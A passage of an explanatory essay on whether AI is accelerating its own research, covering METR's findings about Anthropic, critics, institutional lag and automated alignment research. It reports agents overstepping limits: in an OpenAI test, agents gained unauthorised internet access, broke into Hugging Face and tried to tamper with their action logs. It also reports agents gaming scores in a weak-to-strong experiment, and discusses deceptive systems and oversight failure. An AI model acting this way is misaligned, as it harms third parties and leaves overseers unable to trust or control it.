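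Improvements normally become harder to find, so if compute did not grow faster, some other input to research probably had to increase a great deal. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. On that estimate, if the company is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

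Some of the evidence for this guess is public. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up their work, and one described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at a time to see which worked. 80,000 Hours also notes that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But this timing is weak evidence, because METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share grew afterwards.

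METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. It found no important shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas, or compute for training and experiments. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Reasons for doubt

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase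 the risks that worry METR.

METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Full publication might not have settled the question, because much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team disagreed about it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position on the company's internal threshold for dangerous acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's stock market filing now says the company has crossed that threshold.

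The estimate also depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic's earlier technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would also be consistent with a single jump from a new model called Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

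The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related objection, which 80,000 Hours considers the strongest it has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. His objection can hold even if METR is right about compute, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can still put an unusually large share into one model. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well.

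METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of about two. These checks are evidence against a jump with no lasting acceleration, as dprkay accepts, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

Even a lasting acceleration need not come from AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the scores of OpenAI's models also began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This happened when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough at coding to have caused the change, but the faster pace continued. Scores for Anthropic's models did not accelerate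 then, so their acceleration in late 2025 might come from the same advance in training, a year later.

This is a serious problem for the public version of METR's argument. Although a breakthrough that improves one model cannot explain a year of faster progress, a new training method can, because researchers may spend years improving it and scaling it up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have been catching up, since its acceleration looks smaller relative to other companies' models than relative to its own past. Alternatively, Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than its competitors had.

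Defenders of the report reply that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not its main reason. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The published evidence that progress has accelerated is much better than the published evidence about what caused it. Even on Ord's reading, progress is 40% faster than before, but the estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration rests mostly on material that outsiders cannot examine.

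The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and warned that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

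A productivity gain for individuals is also different from a gain for the company. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, described in the previous section, gave labour about a third of the weight in research effort and compute about two-thirds. With those weights, a workforce that became 12 times as productive without more compute would multiply research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. The polls are therefore compatible with the company's pace having doubled, though they do not confirm it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such surveys mostly capture impressions and do not correspond to any definite measure of productivity.

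The index is also limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Nobody knows whether work with vague goals and no clear right answer has sped up as much. The error could go in either direction, because METR has also seen cases in which the index rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Mathematics may be an example. The rise in AI systems' scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, even though, according to 80,000 Hours, the systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

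METR did not find that Claude develops its own successors. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although some signs suggest that independent work by AI will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Company claims and outside tests

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a piece of work when it does it from beginning to end while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on the judgement of the systems being measured.

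The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude did its quarter of the work instantly and people did everything else at their usual pace. Projects would take about 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI has caused most of a doubling in speed, much of the gain must come from help with work that people still lead. This agrees with what METR heard in its interviews.

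OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, announcing in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

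Ramez Naam draws a much less dramatic conclusion from OpenAI's data. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses newer data to examine time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew between June and October, but far more slowly than benchmark trends predict. Naam finds a similar gap in Google's data. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published comparable detail. He and METR could therefore both be right, but about different companies.

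*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole research projects instead of separate tasks. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, received research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both resulting papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, did similarly on one of the two questions. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and both developers have since built stronger models. But the test shows that agents can build an experiment without producing a result that experts in the subject accept.

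### Why the measures disagree

80,000 Hours and Naam have compared the present with the same forecast and drawn opposite conclusions. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they become superintelligent at the end of 2027. 80,000 Hours says reality may be a few months ahead of the scenario, because the doubling METR found does not happen in it until early 2027. Naam finds that the research tasks AI systems can do at OpenAI are much shorter than the scenario predicts, and concludes that reality is behind it and falling further behind.

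Part of the explanation is that METR estimated how fast the models improve, while Naam looked at how much real work they can finish. A company's models could improve twice as fast as before and still be unable to write an acceptable paper. Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, because a computer has to be able to mark them. Naam calls this a selection bias. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several public measures after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

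The measures also cover different models. A public index can include only models that outsiders can test, whereas a company can count systems it finished last month and may never release. If developers keep their best systems for their own research, a public index will miss the latest progress when knowing about it matters most.

Totals for the whole industry can also mislead because they can accelerate even when no individual company does. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Conversely, an index of the best model available can miss an acceleration, because a company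 that speeds up while it is behind doesn't affect the index until it overtakes the leader.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. The threshold of r = 1 applies after full automation. Self-sustaining feedback is harder to reach while people still do much of the work, because a better model speeds up only part of the process.

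A July 2026 note on METR's website describes *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the paper by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues that separates the uses of compute, as a model of how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' judgement in September. Both judgements came before METR's results and before Anthropic had finished the newest model METR examined.

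Tom Davidson, whose calculations on compute bottlenecks were described earlier, divides the feedback into three links in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's findings show that the first link is stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour.

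Davidson changed his mind much less about the link from labour to total effort. Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace without an obvious shortage of compute, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks that some economists have proposed. But a shortage might appear later, and some algorithms may emerge only when companies train larger systems. On the link from effort to better models, he notes that part of recent progress came from discoveries such as reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore conclude that research effort produces more progress than people had thought.

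Davidson concludes that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. That seems right, because an intelligence explosion would need the feedback to stay strong through many rounds of improvement, and the data cover only one year, when people still directed the work.

### What AI researchers expect

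For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's models began to improve faster. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and rules the researchers thought important.

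Most of the 25 interviewees expected automation to come in stages. AI would first help researchers work faster, mainly by writing code. It would then handle parts of a project alone while people directed the project overall, and eventually it would run whole cycles of research. Judging by METR's findings, Anthropic is somewhere between the first two stages. Twenty of the interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it would happen and whether explosive growth would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. This may be because company researchers know more from using unreleased systems, or because people who already expected rapid progress chose to work there, and interviews cannot show which.

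The sample is also unlikely to represent the field. The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom only 25 agreed, and they found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or recommendations from other participants. People who had thought most about the subject were therefore more likely to take part.

Twenty participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on circumstances such as the company's culture. Those who expected internal use said that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up compute needed for research. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. The participants were divided over whether governments should set red lines, limits that would trigger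 a strong response if crossed, but almost all supported measures to make companies' work more transparent.

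## Why might society be unable to catch up?

If legislatures, courts and hospitals sped up as much as AI research did, society could respond to an intelligence explosion as well as it responds to slower change. The argument for preparing in advance therefore depends on its second premise, that institutions and safety work would fall behind, and on its third, that some of the mistakes people made while they were behind would be permanent.

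### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would have happened if every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days. If political events had sped up as well, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

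The danger is that invention can speed up much more than people's ability to deal with it. If people also thought, argued and learned ten times as fast, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century at its usual length, with the same inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would face the same decisions with a tenth of the time to understand them.

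MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to compress a future century in this way. In March 2025, they estimated that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year. They estimated that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because the amount of hardware for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and each unit of it could do ten times as much work as the year before. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

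This argument is weaker than the one about AI improving its own software, because most technology also requires laboratories, factories and trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect progress to speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. A compressed century would therefore produce a different mix of inventions than an ordinary one, and the danger would depend on whether the harmful inventions came before ways to cope with them.

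### A law that takes 40 months

The European Union's AI Act gives an idea of how far legislation could fall behind. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force about 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out during that time, in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not specifically cover.

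The table shows how many years of AI progress, at today's pace, would fit into the same 40 months if progress were faster. The last column shows how long legislators would have before AI advanced as much as it now does in 40 months.

| Pace of AI progress | Progress during 40 months | Time available to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 3.3 years | 40 months |
| Twice today's pace | 6.7 years | 20 months |
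| Ten times today's pace | 33 years | 4 months |

The calculation ignores the fact that institutions can hurry. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced automatic halts in trading within weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a vaccine less than a year after scientists had identified the virus. But fixed procedures still take time. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the key meeting on that vaccine took place almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, it would make as much progress in a month as it now makes in ten.

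Governments also tend to act quickly after visible harm. Everyone could see the pandemic, whereas the early stages of an intelligence explosion might be visible only inside a few companies. Laws that name particular abilities or amounts of compute can soon be out of date, but some laws do not need to keep up with AI progress. For example, a duty to report serious accidents stays useful however capable the models become.

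### Threats that outrun defences

Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally with design, defenders could fall behind because they have more to do afterwards. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

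Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous virus takes 12 months to design, and that a vaccine takes two months to design and ten to test, manufacture and distribute. If AI made only design ten times as fast, the virus would take 1.2 months and the vaccine 10.2. Attackers could then design eight viruses, instead of one, in the time defenders need to produce and distribute a vaccine.

This example is unfair to defenders because it counts only the design stage of an attack. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that a biological attacker must also obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from instructions. AI speeds up these steps less, and each gives defenders a chance to intervene. The real gap would therefore be smaller than eight to one,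 though nobody knows by how much.

Computer security is more evenly balanced, because attack and defence are both largely digital. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that automated tools for finding security flaws have been far better than unaided people for years, and that anyone can use them for free. The tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But the balance failed for a brief period in the history of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

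Society also has to fix flaws after finding them. A large software company can repair its products quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which lack the staff to defend themselves. The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that a model capable of helping with biological weapons might appear before adequate safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards came a year later, people could misuse the model in the meantime.

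### Losing the knowledge to intervene

Society might also become less able to respond as the explosion continued. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over research, people could lose both the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Researchers who no longer write training code or read raw experimental results have to rely on an AI system's account of both, and their younger colleagues may never learn the work. Misaligned systems could then corrupt the training of their successors, and few people would be able to detect it. A government that discovered the problem could not quickly replace the missing expertise, because researchers take years to train.

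This process has started but is far from complete. Some staff at the leading companies delegate all their coding to AI, according to Chan and colleagues. But Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

Automation can also create work for supervisors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and controlling how they do it. They expect supervisors to rely on audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutdowns rather than approve every action. If every action needed approval, people would either approve actions without properly reviewing them or lose to competitors with fewer checks.

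Monitoring AI research helps only if somebody understands the results. If the research became too fast or too complicated for people to follow, they would need AI systems to do most of the monitoring, and Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to make such oversight reliable. They also say that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

### Decisions that outlast the people who made them

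Falling behind does less harm if people can correct the result later, and they often can. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The critics lost at first, but they still had lawyers, votes and the ability to write software. A decision becomes locked in when it takes away those means of reversing it.

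Weapons could prevent society from catching up. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, after which its rivals could no longer make it share power or change course. Fear of this outcome alone might cause irreversible harm, because rivals might attack before the lead became decisive.

Control of resources could be just as lasting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect new technology to make resources beyond Earth valuable and to start a race to seize them. The winner would have the means to defend its claims and expand, and latecomers might have nothing left to negotiate over.

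Rules could become entrenched too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments may have to decide whether some AI systems deserve rights. If governments decided against rights, companies might build industries on that decision and then spend heavily to defend it. If governments granted rights too hastily, including the right to vote, the AI systems could use their votes to prevent a reversal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some protections are possible only in advance, such as agreements to share power after very advanced AI is developed. Countries that do not know which of them will lead have a reason to accept such an agreement as insurance, but a country that is already ahead has much less reason to accept it.

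None of this has happened with AI, so the case for lock-in relies on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, some of which count against it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not gain permanent dominance. But rivals in AI might not have as long to catch up. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, four years would bring as much progress as 40 years at today's pace.

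### What forecasters expect

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 people how likely an acceleration was and what it would do to society. Eight were experts in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The other ten were superforecasters, people whose predictions in forecasting competitions had been highly accurate.

The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. For example, using twice the compute with algorithms that are twice as efficient is a fourfold increase. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

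The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had surpassed human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Neither group thought success on day-long research tasks would reveal much, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates in similar proportions, so the gap remained. If both had tripled their estimates, for instance, 18% would have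 become 54%, and 0.5% only 1.5%.

In their explanations, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean AI had reached human level in all areas, and that this would transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean human-level AI, and they expected physical and technical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about the second premise, whether the world outside AI research would have time to respond.

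The study is too small to show who is right. METR describes its results as only suggestive, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. The events are also imperfect tests of the argument, since people could lose control of AI systems without any sudden change in energy consumption. The acceleration estimates are out of date, because the participants gave them more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

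### The case that society has time

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the world might respond as slowly as the superforecasters expect. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. They divide technological change into four stages: inventing new methods, turning them into products, people and companies deciding to use those products, and that use spreading through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and an intelligence explosion would directly speed up only the first.

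Electric power shows how slow the later stages can be. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety concerns slow the process further. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool from the health-software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics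 for the condition.

Learning from experience is also much slower outside a computer. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, data and better software, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let cars crash millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same obstacle wherever AI has to learn by experimenting on people or organisations, and they think societies should not remove it.

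People also use new products less than headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also protects society against misaligned AI. They argue that a system has to perform well in less important work before an organisation trusts it with important decisions, and that one that misunderstood its instructions would fail at this stage. Bostrom's treacherous turn is an objection to this argument, because a deceptive system would pass these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers can examine a system's internal workings,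 and that better AI will also be better at exposing deception.

If they are right about the pace, governments have time to build resilience, which is the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They would rather governments do this than keep advanced AI out of most people's hands, partly because resilience does not depend on predicting which danger will come first. Better computer security, for example, protects a hospital against both human criminals and AI systems.

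### What has happened in 2026

Developments in the wider economy have mostly fitted their account. Thompson (2026), a journalist much more worried about AI's dangers than they are, responds to it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They say he still agrees that effects on jobs have been slow, and that he points to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. In November, Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Narayanan still expects the main effects to take decades, as he explains in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*.

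In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organisations change limits the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do. METR's finding about Anthropic does not contradict this, because it concerns the models and not their effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe predictions of a compressed century as technological determinism, the view that technology will overcome all human and organisational obstacles.

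The argument that AI will be adopted slowly looks weaker inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic is unusual in having expert staff and using its own product, so this is weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a bank could change. But an intelligence explosion would not require hospitals or banks to adopt AI, because a single company could complete the feedback loop on its own.

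An incident in July 2026 also counts against the claim that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on computer security tasks that each was supposed to do in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If such a test counts as deployment, then AI systems can do harm without first proving themselves in less important work.

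In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs but not to misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change. For misuse, they rely on the balance between attack and defence and on society's efforts to build resilience.

Slow adoption therefore has risks as well as benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the cost of not modernising is enormous. If hospitals and power companies take as long to install AI-based defences, attackers who can use the same models immediately will gain an advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow, but they disagree about which effects of AI this slowness will delay. It will probably delay most economic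 benefits and most job losses, but it will not delay attacks or research inside AI companies.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also rejects the view that society can control AI systems safely without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, arguing that better technical design cannot remove obstacles in the outside world. But they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now say society needs evidence on several subjects, including the prospects for recursive self-improvement, and they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how AI changes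 society.

Slow adoption would help only if governments used the time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's efforts to build resilience underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit the American government is not known for doing these things well.

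## Could AI systems do the preparing?

Governments that are slow to prepare might hope that AI will do the work for them. If AI speeds up all research, that will include research on alignment, vaccines, computer security and policy. If research were ten times as fast three years from now, a year of work by today's researchers would save only about five weeks of work then, and some of today's work would concern kinds of AI that were no longer used. On this view, people should concentrate on aligning the first very capable AI systems and leave the rest of the preparation to those systems.

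In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this reasoning is often right. Someone who expects AI to transform drug discovery soon has little reason to fund more manual drug searches, because the results would matter only until the AI arrived. The case for waiting looks even stronger for problems that will arise only after superintelligence, since a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the preparations useless, while an aligned one could solve the problems better than people can.

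But if AI were also advancing ten times as fast, a safeguard five weeks late might arrive after the danger it was meant to prevent.

### When a problem can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should not leave a problem for aligned AI to solve later if the problem will arise before that AI is available, if the chance to solve it will have passed by then, or if early choices will determine who gets the AI's help and how they use it.

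Humans could seize power before superintelligence is available to help prevent it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. It would then control any superintelligence that followed, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of a takeover by AI, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than seize power alone. People can sometimes postpone a problem until advanced AI can help with it. For example, countries could agree not to send spacecraft to settle other star systems until they had used advanced AI to work out how to govern such settlement.

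Chances to act can disappear because early rules tend to last. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The previous major space agreement has been in force for nearly 60 years with almost no changes. Political leaders and chief executives also tend to stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends.

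Early choices could also determine whether good advice reaches the people who need it. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Politicians who can use them might still ignore correct advice, as they often ignore human experts. Developers decide whether an AI adviser challenges its users' opinions or flatters them, and whether it helps politicians who put their own interests first.

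### A training problem and a treaty

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, is an alignment problem that can largely wait. Researchers have benchmarks that measure it, AI systems can already look for remedies, and developers can try one without negotiating with rivals. A remedy found next year would be as useful as one found today, as long as developers applied it before relying on the model for anything important.

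An agreement between the United States and China on who may control advanced AI is different because it appeals to both only while neither is sure of winning. Suppose that one country has an 80% chance of developing superintelligence first and the other has a 20% chance. If the winner would take everything, both might prefer an agreement that guarantees them 80% and 20% of the resulting power, because most people prefer a certain share to an all-or-nothing gamble. Later AI could draft a better treaty, but it could not restore the uncertainty that made both countries want one.

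The winner might break its promise, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such a commitment credible, and suggest that AI could help. Countries might therefore leave some of the technical work on enforcement until later. But they might refuse to sign until they have a reliable way to enforce the agreement, and by the time AI provides one, the leader may no longer want to sign.

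### Experiments with automated researchers

Researchers working with Anthropic have tested how much alignment research AI can already do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People would face a larger version of this problem if they had to supervise AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

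The student was a language model about eight times as large as its teacher. On the main task, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, but it could learn only from the teacher's imperfect predictions. The score was the student's improvement over the teacher, divided by the improvement it would have made if it had been trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be right 80% of the time, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

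Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings with each other, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000. This shows how easily a company can buy more research of this kind. It doesn't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week.

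The agents' methods were less reliable in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring answers, and suspect that a better attempt might have worked.

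The agents also found ways to get high scores without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some discovered correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified the cheating they detected, but they had predicted none of these tricks. When they tried to prevent them, the agents found new ones.

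Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it chose was unusually well suited to automation because a computer could score every attempt. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems, with ten common alignment failures that included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours.

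Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33 but the geometric mean would be 0. Using the geometric mean made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

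For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in most of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

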